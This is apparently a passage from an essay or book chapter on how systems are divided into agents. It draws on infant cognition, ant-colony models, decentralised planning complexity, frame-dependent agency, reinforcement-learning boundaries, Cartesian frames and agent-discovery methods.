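*Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* (Mascaro and Csibra, 2022) tests whether infants judge two agents together. Thirty-two fourteen-month-olds watched an animation of two agents working on a shared task. In the crucial test, each agent acted efficiently given what the other was doing, but the pair sometimes used more effort than necessary. Infants looked about 0.8 standard deviations longer when the pair wasted effort, a large difference for a study of this kind.

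An infant who judged each agent separately would have seen nothing odd, so the infants must have been considering the pair, though not necessarily as one agent. A person can add up two people's effort while knowing that they are separate people, and infants had no reason to forget that the animation showed two agents.

### English and Japanese speakers

Language might also affect how people divide what they see. *How Early is Infants' Attention to Objects and Actions Shaped by Culture?* describes experiments with two-year-olds from the United States, Korea and China. The children watched a film of a girl petting a toy dog while an adult described it with a made-up word. Some heard that the girl was "petting the blick", and others heard that she was "blicking the dog". The experimenters then asked the children to find the blick, or the blicking, in two new scenes, one with the same object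 and one with the same action. The children's choices depended on whether they had heard the word as a noun or a verb, because they used the grammar to work out whether it referred to the object or the action.

Words for groups seem to be harder to learn. Bloom and Kelemen (1995) tried to teach children and adults new collective nouns, words like "family" or "flock" that name several things as one, and report mixed success. They argue that children's concept of an individual is more abstract than their concept of a whole object, and that children can use grammar to recognize when a new word refers to such an individual.

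An English speaker can say "two candles" but has to say "two pieces of wax", because "candle" is a noun for things we count and "wax" is a noun for stuff. Japanese nouns don't divide in this way, and a speaker who wants to count candles adds a counting word, much as English speakers do with "pieces". Imai and Gentner (1997) asked whether this difference makes speakers of the two languages see different things. They showed children and adults an item, gave it a made-up name and asked which of two other items had the same name. A person who chose the item with the same shape but a different material had taken the word to name a kind of object. A person who chose the item with the same material but a different shape had taken it to name a kind of stuff.

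English and Japanese speakers both usually chose by shape when the item was complicated, such as a kitchen tool. When it was simple, such as a moulded lump of wax, English speakers still tended to choose by shape, but Japanese speakers were more likely to choose by material. One could conclude that English speakers see the lump as an object, while Japanese speakers see it as an amount of wax.

Li, Dunham and Carey (2009) gave a different explanation. An English speaker who hears an unfamiliar noun can guess that it is probably a word for a thing, because most English nouns for items like these are. A Japanese speaker has no such reason to guess this. The two could therefore see the lump of wax the same way and still guess differently about the word. Li and her co-authors reproduced the original finding in five experiments and extended it to speakers of Mandarin, which also uses counting words.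 In a sixth experiment, they asked people about the items without making them interpret a noun, and the difference between the language groups disappeared.

The sixth experiment found no difference, but a more sensitive test might still find a small effect of language on how people see such items. If the original result reflected a lasting difference in how people see the world, though, that difference should have appeared in the sixth experiment too. The complicated items suggest why speakers of such different languages agree so often. People can see that a whisk didn't get its shape by accident, as a lump of wax might have.

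## An ant colony as many animals or as one

A modeller can describe the same system as many agents or as one and compare the results line by line. *Formal Interpretation of a Multi-Agent Society As a Single Agent* (Bosse and Treur, 2006) does this with a small simulated ant colony. In the first description, three ants lay and follow trails of pheromone, a chemical that ants can smell. In the second, the colony is a single animal with three paws.

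### Three ants and ten paths

The simulated world is a network of eight locations and ten paths, with a nest at one location and food at another. All three ants start at the nest, and at first there is no pheromone anywhere. Each ant follows the same few rules:

- At a fork, it compares the paths ahead and takes the one with more pheromone. If neither has any, it takes a path that the modellers chose for it in advance.
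- On a path, it drops some pheromone and walks on to the other end.
- At the food, it picks some up and leaves by whichever path has more pheromone, even if it has just come that way.
- At the nest, it puts the food down and sets out again.

The first ant to find the food therefore usually goes home along its own trail. This strengthens the trail, so other ants are more likely to choose it at a fork. No ant remembers where the food is, so the only lasting record is the pheromone, which fades if no ant renews it.

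### One animal with three paws

The single animal starts with all three paws at the nest. For each path it has a belief about how relevant the path is, which the model represents as a number, and every number starts at zero. When a paw reaches a fork, the animal moves it onto the path that it believes to be more relevant. Bosse and Treur translate this description into the other one item by item:

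| One animal | Three ants |
|---|---|
| How relevant it believes a path to be | How much pheromone is on the path |
| Where a paw is | Where an ant is |
| It observes where a paw is | An ant observes where it is itself |
| It moves a paw onto a path | An ant walks onto a path |
| It picks up or puts down food with a paw | An ant picks up or puts down food |
| A paw is carrying food | An ant is carrying food |
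| Nothing | An ant senses the pheromone on a path |
| Nothing | An ant drops pheromone on a path |

The layout of the network is the same in both descriptions. The translation also works for rules and longer statements, because it replaces each item and keeps words such as "not", "if" and "some". For example, "At some time, some paw is at the food" becomes "at some time, some ant is at the food".

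The relevance of a path and the pheromone on it change by the same formula:

new level = old level × decay + increment × number of ants (or paws) on the path

Suppose the old level is 20, the decay is 0.9 and the increment is 5. If two ants are on the path, the new level is 20 × 0.9 + 2 × 5 = 28. If the path is empty, the level falls to 18.

In the first description, 28 is an amount of chemical, with 18 units left over from before and two fresh deposits of 5. In the second, 28 is how relevant the animal now believes the path to be. Its belief had faded to 18, and it added 10 when it noticed two of its paws on the path. If this path forks with another whose level is 18, an ant arriving by a third path will choose the one with 28, and so will the animal when it moves a paw.

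### Why the translation runs one way

Everything in the single animal's description has a counterpart in the colony's, but the last two rows of the table show parts of the colony's description that have no counterpart in the animal's. An ant has to sense the pheromone before it can act on it, while the animal goes straight from a belief to moving a paw. An ant also has to drop pheromone to raise the level on a path, while the animal changes its belief when it notices a paw there. As a result, the colony needs eighteen rules and the animal needs sixteen. Three of the animal's rules each correspond to two of the colony's rules working together.

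The extra items in the three-ant description matter when something goes wrong. If one ant loses its sense of smell, the pheromone is still on the path and the other two can still follow it. In the single-animal description, all the paws depend on one belief about the path. To describe the fault, a modeller would have to add a state in which that belief fails to reach one paw, which would bring back the sensing step that the simpler description had removed. The translation between the two descriptions works because every simulated ant senses the pheromone wherever it needs to.

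The description with three ants covers more situations and the one with a single animal is shorter, so they are not equally good for every purpose. This resembles Dennett's story of Jones and Brown, who bet on the same dots using patterns of different complexity, except that here the two users make the same predictions as long as the ants can smell. The ant example gives only limited support to the middle reading, on which several divisions are equally correct.

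The second description also includes nothing to connect the paws, such as legs or a body, and they can be at opposite ends of the network. If you picked up one ant, the others would stay where they were, so they would count as three things by the test that separates a chair from the floor. The case for calling them one animal depends on the beliefs.

### Whether a trail can be a belief

Bosse and Treur use an argument from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) to defend calling a chemical on a path a belief, against the possible objection that this only changes the label. Clark and Chalmers hold that a process outside the head should count as part of thinking if we would count it as such inside the head. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about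 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about 1,000.

In Clark and Chalmers's main example, Inga and Otto both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

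Clark and Chalmers argue that it takes "one step too many" to say that Otto only believed the address was in his notebook, and learned where the museum was when he read it. Explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would be needlessly complicated in the same way. If Otto and his notebook are a single system, looking up an address isn't perception, because the information doesn't come from outside the system. Likewise, when a modeller treats the colony as a single animal with the pheromone inside it, the animal no longer has to observe the pheromone.

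Clark and Chalmers list four features that make it reasonable to call Otto's notebook entry a belief. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it is there. Bosse, Jonker and colleagues, in *Simulation and Analysis of Shared Extended Mind*, checked these features against simulated colonies of up to 50 ants and concluded that all four apply. The ants always sense the pheromone before choosing a direction, can do so at once, always act on it, and find it where earlier ants dropped it.

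The fourth feature fits less well than this suggests, because Bosse and colleagues leave out the word "consciously". An ant that drops pheromone on every path it walks hasn't accepted any claim about those paths. But Clark and Chalmers doubted that the fourth feature was necessary, so the comparison doesn't fail on this point alone.

It is harder to say whose belief the trail is. Otto's notebook is his own, but an ant often follows pheromone that other ants have left. In *Collective Representational Content for Shared Extended Mind* (2006), Bosse, Jonker and colleagues describe such trails as external mental states that members of a social species create and use together. Clark and Chalmers also allow that one person's beliefs could partly consist of another person's mental states, for instance in an unusually interdependent couple.

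Sharing a record, though, doesn't turn several believers into one. Three flatmates may rely on a shared shopping list as much as Otto relies on his notebook, but they are still three shoppers. Clark and Chalmers's argument can at most explain why a trail counts as a belief. Bosse and Treur need a further reason to assign all the beliefs to one animal, and the reason they can offer is that this description is simpler and still matches what the colony does.

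Bosse and Treur support this with Dennett's remark that you can easily predict that someone will duck a thrown brick if you treat them as having beliefs, but that working it out from protons is hopeless. They want to extend this kind of explanation from individuals to groups. In the abstract of *Formal Interpretation of a Multi-Agent Society As a Single Agent*, they ask to what extent this is possible for a society of agents, and they answer with one worked example. A different society might be harder to interpret as a single agent, especially if its members had private memories.

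The animal in Bosse and Treur's model has beliefs but no desires or intentions. It carries food to the nest because a rule makes it do so, and nothing in the model represents wanting food. Bosse and Treur expect the method to extend to desires and intentions but haven't yet shown that it does.

Second, they ask whether proofs carry over from the animal to the colony. Suppose the animal's rules imply that it will eventually bring food home. A modeller would like to conclude that the colony will too, without working through the longer set of rules. There is some reason to hope so, because the translation preserves the logical structure of statements. But one step for the animal can correspond to two steps for an ant, each with its own delay, so a proof that the food will arrive by a certain time might not carry over.

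### One controller or several

Bosse and Treur started with fixed rules and looked for two ways to describe them. A modeller who wants to find the best rules has a different problem, because a colony treated as a single animal could use information that no ant has.

When the animal moves a paw at a fork, its rules use only its beliefs about the paths that meet there. But it has beliefs about all ten paths, so a better set of rules might use them all, for example by sending a paw from the nest towards a promising path on the far side of the network. An ant couldn't follow the translation of that rule, because it senses pheromone only on the paths beside it. So although the existing rules translate perfectly, the colony may be unable to follow the best rules for the single animal.

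Researchers who study planning use different models depending on who has which information:

- In a *Markov decision process*, one controller sees the complete state of the world at each step and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward.
- In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, one controller receives only an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, and chooses on the basis of its observations so far.
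- In a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, several agents each receive their own observations and choose their own actions. Their actions together affect the next state and the reward, which they share.
- A *decentralised Markov decision process* also has several agents with separate observations, but anyone who put these observations together would know the complete state.

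The aim in each model is to maximise the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. A planner can work out instructions for all the agents beforehand, but in the decentralised models each agent has to carry them out using only its own observations. The agents all share the same aim, so conflict isn't what makes them separate.

Three ants are at a nest with four paths leading away. A crumb that only three ants together can move is at the end of one path, with each path equally likely. The ants get a reward of 1 if they all choose the right path and 0 otherwise. Since each ant has four actions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint actions.

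A controller that knows where the crumb is and moves all three ants will always get the reward. Three separate ants will do just as well if they all know where it is. But if only one ant knows and can't tell the others, their best plan is to agree on a path beforehand, which will succeed only a quarter of the time. There are 64 joint actions in each case, and the results differ only because of who knows where the crumb is.

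Separate agents can also fail when they all have the same information. If there were a crumb at the end of every path, four of the 64 joint actions would be equally good. A single controller could pick any of them, but three ants that hadn't agreed on a path and chose at random would end up together only one time in sixteen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) warns that treating a group with a shared reward as one agent correctly shows how well the group could do, but leaves out which of several equally good joint actions each member will choose.

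### Why separate information makes planning harder

Private information also makes the best plan harder to find. Suppose each of the three ants either smells food or doesn't, which gives eight combinations of signals. A controller that receives all three signals can choose the best of 64 joint actions for each combination separately, which takes at most 8 × 64 = 512 evaluations.

A planner for separate ants can't choose actions for each combination of signals separately. An ant that smells food has to do the same thing whatever the other two smell, so changing its action affects four of the eight combinations. Each ant needs a rule that gives it one action for each signal. There are 4² = 16 such rules for one ant and 16³ = 4,096 combinations of rules for all three. The controller with pooled signals has far more complete plans available, 64⁸ or about 281 trillion, but it doesn't have to compare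 complete plans because it can choose the actions for each combination of signals separately.

A computer can easily check 4,096 combinations, but the number grows quickly when the ants act more than once. If each ant gets a new signal before each of ten actions and remembers the earlier signals, it needs an instruction for each of 2,046 possible histories. The number of joint plans then has 3,696 digits. A single controller with incomplete information also has many possible histories, but it can replace each one with a list of how likely each state of the world now is. Separate ants can't all work from one such list, because each has received different signals.

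A clever method might avoid checking most of the plans. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no method can be fast in every case. Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory a solution needs as the description of the problem gets longer. The results below apply when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states:

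| Problem | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Markov decision process | The time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. |
| Partially observable Markov decision process | The memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but the best known methods can take exponential time. |
| Either decentralised process, with two or more agents | The problem is NEXP-complete. |

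NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly when it had a choice. The "complete" problems are the hardest in the class. No method can solve all of these in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a widely believed conjecture is true, the decentralised problems take more than exponential time in the worst case.

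The decentralised Markov decision process is the clearest evidence that the difficulty comes from separating the agents' observations, not from the number of actions. If the agents pool their observations, they know the complete state, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If they keep their observations separate, the problem is NEXP-complete, even though the states, actions and rewards are the same.

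Bernstein and colleagues proved this using a puzzle about tiling a square board, with rules about which tiles can be neighbours. The environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together. They can be sure of never losing reward only if they both use the same correct tiling of the entire board. A single controller that knew both squares would only have to find two tiles that fit. The board can also be much larger than its description. A board 1,024 squares wide has more than a million squares, but its width takes only eleven binary digits to write down.

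A modeller can still describe the separate agents as one. Garrido-Merchán discusses an exact way to do this when agents share part of what they have seen. The modeller imagines a "fictitious coordinator" who solves a partially observable problem on their behalf. The coordinator doesn't know the agents' private signals, so instead of choosing an action for each agent, it gives each one a rule for responding to its signals. For the three ants that may or may not smell food, it chooses among 4,096 combinations of rules instead of 64 joint actions. There is now only one decision-maker, but the problem is as hard as before. Bernstein and colleagues take their result as evidence that there is no efficient way to convert the decentralised problems into ordinary partially observable ones.

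A modeller who only wants to describe rules that use local information can therefore safely call the colony one animal. But doing so to compute the best rules means assuming that the ants pool everything they know, which can be false even if they all work for the same goal.

These results are about the worst case, and many colonies may be easier to plan for. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of decentralised problems that range in difficulty from NEXP to polynomial time, including some in which the agents don't affect each other's surroundings or observations. It finds that direct or indirect communication can improve what the agents achieve but doesn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class studied. A pheromone trail is a form of indirect communication, since one ant changes a path and another responds to the change.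 It can help ants find food without making it easier for a modeller to compute their best plan. The ants don't have to compute that plan, because simple rules can bring food home even if they aren't the best ones.

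## A thermostat and a football team: where one agent ends

Bosse and Treur chose their agents first, whether three ants or one animal, and then wrote the rules. When a system already exists, someone has to work out whether it is an agent at all. A thermostat is a standard hard case. It senses the temperature, switches a heater on and off, and keeps the room at about 20°C, but few people believe it wants anything.

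In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the question of whether something is an agent has no answer until someone chooses a reference frame, their term for a set of choices that includes where to draw the boundary.

### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, start from an account of agency that Barandiaran and others published in 2009. On this account, a system is an agent only if it meets four conditions. Each condition requires a choice, and the thermostat can pass or fail depending on what someone chooses:

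| Condition | Choice it needs | Two descriptions of a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. | Where to draw the boundary | The box on the wall, or the box with the heater |
| It is the source of its own actions. | Which causes to include | The box turns on the heater, or the cold air does |
| It has a goal. | What counts as really pursuing a goal | It aims at 20°C, or it just closes a circuit |
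| It adapts its behaviour to the goal. | Which changes count as adapting | It acts differently at 18°C and 22°C, or it always follows one rule |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary of an agent with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what they act and sense with, or just another object in the room.

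The source of an action is sometimes clear. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. But you need a model of what causes what to say this, and somebody has to choose what goes into the model.

Goals are harder, because we can describe any system that produces an output as having one. If a thermostat breaks and always sets the room to 20°C, we can still say that this is its goal. We can even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers face the same problem when they try to infer from a system's behaviour what it is trying to maximise. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out goals they consider meaningless.

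Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The important question is what a given system adapts to.

These choices don't all support the same conclusion. The boundary decides which thing we are talking about. The box on the wall and the box with the heater are different things, so one could be an agent and the other not, without any conflict. Lowe's point about Microsoft and its employees applies here. Abel and colleagues recognize that the boundary might be a special case, and reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

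But some of the disagreements about those conditions look verbal. Suppose one person calls the thermostat adaptive because it responds to the temperature, while another says it isn't because its rule never changes. They agree about everything the thermostat does and would do, and differ only about how to use the word "adaptive", much as Hirsch's two friends differ about "cup".

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because someone has to make it. Their evidence is that many systems meet a condition for agency under one plausible choice and fail it under another. That makes it doubtful whether a thermostat is an agent, but it doesn't show that a person would stop being one under another reasonable choice.

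### When it helps to treat something as an agent

Dennett offers a way to make at least one of these choices. He distinguishes three stances we can take to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we look at what it is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ask what it was built to do and assume that it works. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to it and predict that it will do whatever would serve its desires if its beliefs were true.

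All three kinds of description work for the thermostat. A physicist could calculate when the circuit will close. An electrician knows that the device turns on the heater when the room is colder than the setting. Someone else could say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that it is at 18°C. The last description adds almost nothing to the electrician's, so there is little reason to use it. This kind of description is much more useful for a person, because nobody has a wiring diagram that would predict what she will say at a meeting.

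Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could make this a rule for choosing frames, preferring those that best predict or explain. The choice would no longer be arbitrary, but it might still depend on the perceiver. Just as Jones and Brown did well with different patterns in the same dots, a child who knows nothing about circuits may do best by thinking the thermostat wants the room to be warm.

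### Moving part of the learner into its surroundings

In reinforcement learning, the boundary affects quantities that researchers calculate. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play video games. Such programs commonly shrink the picture on the screen before passing it to the part that learns. Without changing what the computer does, we can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small pictures, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones and shrinks them itself.

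Suppose two screens appear equally often and look identical once shrunk. The player has only one button, which gives a reward of 1 on one screen and 0 on the other. The program predicts a reward of 0.5 every time.

- **If shrinking belongs to the environment,** the agent only ever receives one picture, and pressing the button is like tossing a coin. The average payment is 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right.
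- **If shrinking belongs to the agent,** there are two pictures, for which the right predictions are 1 and 0. The program is wrong by 0.5 each time, and its average squared error is 0.25.

Researchers use errors like this to prove that a learner will do well. The program's average reward is 0.5 under either boundary. A standard formula guarantees an average of at least 0.5 under the first boundary, but only 0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5 under the second, which is useless because no reward is below zero.

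The best way to play can change too. Another of Jiang's examples works like a game that ends in one of two rooms, where the left button wins in room A and the right button wins in room B. A player who can see which room she is in always wins, whatever she did earlier. If a player can't tell the rooms apart, his best strategy is to make room A as likely as possible and always press left at the end. He couldn't learn how to reach room A by watching the first player, because she has no reason to care which room she ends up in.

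These two players correspond to two ways of drawing the boundary between agent and environment. The first player's policy is best if a program's blurred vision belongs to the agent, because the environment then supplies a clear picture of the room. The second player's is best if the blurring belongs to the environment. Jiang takes this to an extreme by including every future random event in the game's state. The environment then contains no chance after the start, and the best player knows every dice roll in advance. This is a legitimate way to describe the game, but it sets a poor standard for judging anyone who plays it.

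Some quantities stay the same wherever you draw the boundary. A fixed program's average score over many games doesn't depend on which parts of the program you call the agent. Jiang contrasts this score with Bellman error, which compares a learner's prediction in a given situation with the average of what it receives next plus what it then predicts. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had shown that nobody can work out this error from ordinary experience, even with unlimited data. Jiang finds this unsurprising, because the same data are compatible with both boundaries and the error is different under each.

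Jiang's result is therefore stronger evidence than the thermostat that something important depends on the boundary. But the result is about the best policy and the size of an error, not whether the program is an agent. Researchers can also separate what depends on the boundary from what doesn't. Jiang did this by reworking the proof that one common learning method succeeds, so that the proof relies only on averages that are the same under every boundary.

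### Would it act differently in a different world?

An experiment might be a better way to find agents than a list of conditions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe may be exactly the right size to stop the water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

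The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left the other 10 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

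An experimenter can find out what moves the mouse by changing how this small world works and giving the mouse time to learn about the change:

- **Move the cheese** so that it is usually on the left. An agent that wants cheese will start choosing left, because its chances are now reversed.
- **Make the mouse's choice irrelevant,** so that it ends up in a random square whatever it does. If it stops responding to where the cheese usually is, then it had been responding because its choice made a difference.
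- **Give out the cheese regardless of where the mouse is.** If it then stops caring how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into a procedure that uses the results of such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

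By this test, the thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The answer depends on where we draw the boundary, but it is clear once the boundary is fixed. Most people pass the test without a designer's help, since they would act differently if you told them that the heater is now a cooler.

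The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues call this choice of variables a frame, and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on it. If we left the cheese out of the mouse example, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its goal. If we left out the mouse's choice, the procedure would label the position as the decision.

The number of agents in a system can depend on how we describe it. In an "actor-critic" machine learning program, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action based on those estimates. When the description includes both parts in full, the procedure finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates. A description with fewer variables has a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and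 colleagues accept both descriptions, though the second is less detailed.

They reject a third description, in which the critic is an agent but the actor isn't. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the reward, when it is. So although "one agent" and "two agents" are both acceptable, some ways of dividing the program are wrong. This counts against Rachum's claim that no agent definition is incorrect.

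The procedure can also miscount agents. In another example, a robot helps a human and both want the same outcome, but only the human knows what she prefers, so the robot has to learn this from what she does. Because all their decisions serve the same goal, the procedure assigns them to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a mistake and suggest that accounting for what each agent remembers might correct it. The ants at the four paths also had a shared reward but separate information.

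### Two players and their team

Kenton and colleagues look for agents in a set of variables. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) start from a proposed agent and ask what it can do. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the world that results from each pair. You can write it as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

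Suppose that two forwards in a football team can each run left or right, and all that matters is whether they end up on the same side. From the first forward's point of view, the second belongs to the environment:

| First forward | Second goes left | Second goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left | Same side | Different sides |
| Goes right | Different sides | Same side |

An agent can ensure a result if one of its rows contains only that result. Neither row here contains only "same side", so the first forward can't ensure that they end up together. The second forward can't ensure it either.

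Now treat the pair as one agent. It has four options, and in this simple version the environment has nothing left to choose:

| Team | Result |
|---|---|
| Both go left | Same side |
| First left, second right | Different sides |
| First right, second left | Different sides |
| Both go right | Same side |

Two of the team's four options put the forwards on the same side and the other two put them on different sides, so the team can ensure either outcome. Each combination has the same result in both tables. The only change is that the second forward now counts as part of the agent rather than the environment.

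Garrabrant and his co-authors call this move internalising, and the reverse move externalising. They define exactly how each changes a table, which lets them say when one agent is a "subagent" of another. The first forward is a subagent of the team because externalising the second forward turns the team's table into the first forward's. An agent that gives up some of its options is also a subagent of its earlier self. For example, if the forwards promise never to split up, the team has two options left instead of four.

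Subagent relations can form chains. If a personal assistant is a subagent of a sales department, and the department is a subagent of a corporation, then the assistant is also a subagent of the corporation, but not necessarily of the finance department.

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, has called for a theory in which groups and their members are the same kind of object. Cartesian frames provide such a theory for agents' options, since the forward and the team are agents in the same sense and the same operations apply to both. But the framework in the paper has no probabilities and no developed theory of what agents want, and Garrabrant and colleagues list both as future work. Until that work is done, the framework can describe what a team can do, but not what it is trying to do or whether its members want the same thing.

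As with the ants, treating the forwards as one agent assumes they have some way to carry out a joint option, such as a plan or a shout. If they don't, the team's table is a poor guide to what will happen on the pitch.

The mathematics also allows a modeller to internalise the weather, which would produce an agent that can choose whether it rains. We can use Cartesian frames to work out what follows from drawing the boundary in a given place, but we need other reasons to include the forwards and leave out the weather.

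### Looking for agency in the system itself

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object to this dependence on frames in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They write that the view of Abel and colleagues "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", in which case agency could not be an objective feature of anything.

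They propose to look at how a system processes information, and they sort systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems react to their input without any memory. Apart from random noise, you could work out the input from the output.
- **Class II** systems have internal states or transform their input in a way that you can't reverse, but how they do this never changes.
- **Class III** systems change how they transform their input as a result of their own past activity.

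Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must be Class III to be an agent, but that this isn't sufficient. This requirement fits the common view that thermostats aren't agents. It also rules out systems that merely look purposeful, which a test of behaviour alone could misclassify as agents.

But the classes don't apply straightforwardly to a thermostat. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I. If the heater is on, though, the room could be at 15°C or 18°C, so you can't work out the input from the output. They put "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use that name for a controller that is either fully on or fully off. Which class a thermostat belongs to seems to depend on how finely we describe its inputs and outputs.

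The boundary matters here too, because a thermostat doesn't change its own rules, but a larger system that includes designers who revise it after complaints does. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another. Their classes may be a good way to compare systems, but someone still has to pick out the systems first.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a doctoral thesis by Martin Biehl, also tries to find the systems. It starts with a set of variables that change over time according to fixed probabilities, and looks for patterns in which every part makes every other part more likely. It calls these patterns entities. The idea is that half a living organism is much rarer than a whole one, so where you find one half, you can expect the other.

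One test case in the thesis has two independent variables that never change, like two switches that someone sets at random and then leaves alone. The chance that the first switch is up now is one half, and so is the chance that it is up a moment later. If these events were unrelated, the chance of both would be one quarter. It is one half because the switch stays where it is, so "up now and up later" is an entity. The chance that both switches are up now is one quarter, as expected for unrelated events, so the pair isn't an entity. The calculation separates the two switches without anyone specifying in advance that there are two things.

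The thesis also addresses persistence. If you look for gliders in the Game of Life one step at a time, you then have to decide which gliders at successive steps are the same glider. This is usually easy, but when two gliders collide and one comes out, it isn't clear which of them survived, if either did. The thesis avoids matching gliders between steps by looking for patterns that already extend through time.

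The thesis acknowledges that its method has limits. Soap bubbles qualify as entities, just as organisms do, and the thesis doesn't define pursuing a goal, so the method can't yet be used to identify which entities are agents. The calculation also becomes impractical for large systems, because it has to consider every partition of a pattern, and the number of partitions grows rapidly with the pattern's size.

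A statistical method can therefore leave less of the division to the person using it, but someone still has to supply the variables. If the description of the switches recorded only whether they were in the same position, the calculation could never find two of them. Statistics about what a system does also may not reveal what it would do if its circumstances changed. Kenton and colleagues make this point against an earlier proposal to identify agents by how well a goal compresses a description of their behaviour. The rock in the pipe could pass that test, because its behaviour happens to be ideal for stopping water. We would have to change the pipe to discover that the rock isn't trying to do anything.

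### Is agency like velocity?

Kagan and colleagues assume that something relative to a frame can't be objective. Velocity shows that this is false. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and anyone who knows how fast the train is going can convert one into the other:

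velocity relative to the ground = velocity relative to the train + velocity of the train

The rule also works backwards, by subtraction. At these speeds, some things are the same in every frame. If a second passenger is sitting down, the first is moving 5 km/h faster than the second, whether we measure both from the train or from the ground, so two observers with different figures can check that they are describing the same events.

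If agency were relative in the same way, the objection would fail. To show that it is, we would need to know exactly what a frame is, how to convert a description from one frame to another, and what stays the same when we do. Observing that different choices give different answers is not enough. Abel and colleagues say they have no rigorous definition of a frame yet, though they suspect the pieces of one already exist.

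The work above contains some of those pieces. For boundaries, internalising and externalising are close to conversion rules, because they specify exactly how the table changes when the second forward joins or leaves the agent. Jiang's average score is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, like the difference in speed between the passengers.

Changing the level of description is less like changing velocity, because it can lose information. If we record only whether the forwards are on the same side, the team's options "both go left" and "both go right" become identical rows, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as one option. We can't tell from this shorter table which side the forwards ran to, so a coach who wants to attack on the left needs the longer one. In mechanics, by contrast, a physicist on the train can predict everything that a physicist on the ground can.

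The choices about goals and adaptivity fit the comparison worst. They are more like deciding how fast a car has to go before we call it "fast". One person may say 100 km/h and another 150, but no conversion is needed, because they agree about the car's speed and differ only about when to call it fast. Similarly, once we have chosen the box on the wall as the system, it is a fact that the thermostat turns on the heater at 18°C and would do the same if a cooler were connected instead. People can decide whether that is enough to call it an agent, but their decision doesn't change how it behaves.

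## Three firms and a possible cartel

A belief about how many agents there are can change what happens if the person who holds it acts on it, whereas calling a thermostat an agent doesn't change the temperature of the room. Suppose three firms sell the same product, and one of them suspects that the other two secretly set their output together. It will plan for one rival instead of two, and all three firms' profits will depend on its guess. In *Agency Equilibrium*, Newton (2019) adapts a standard tool of game theory to cases like this, in which players don't know which of the others decide as a single agent.

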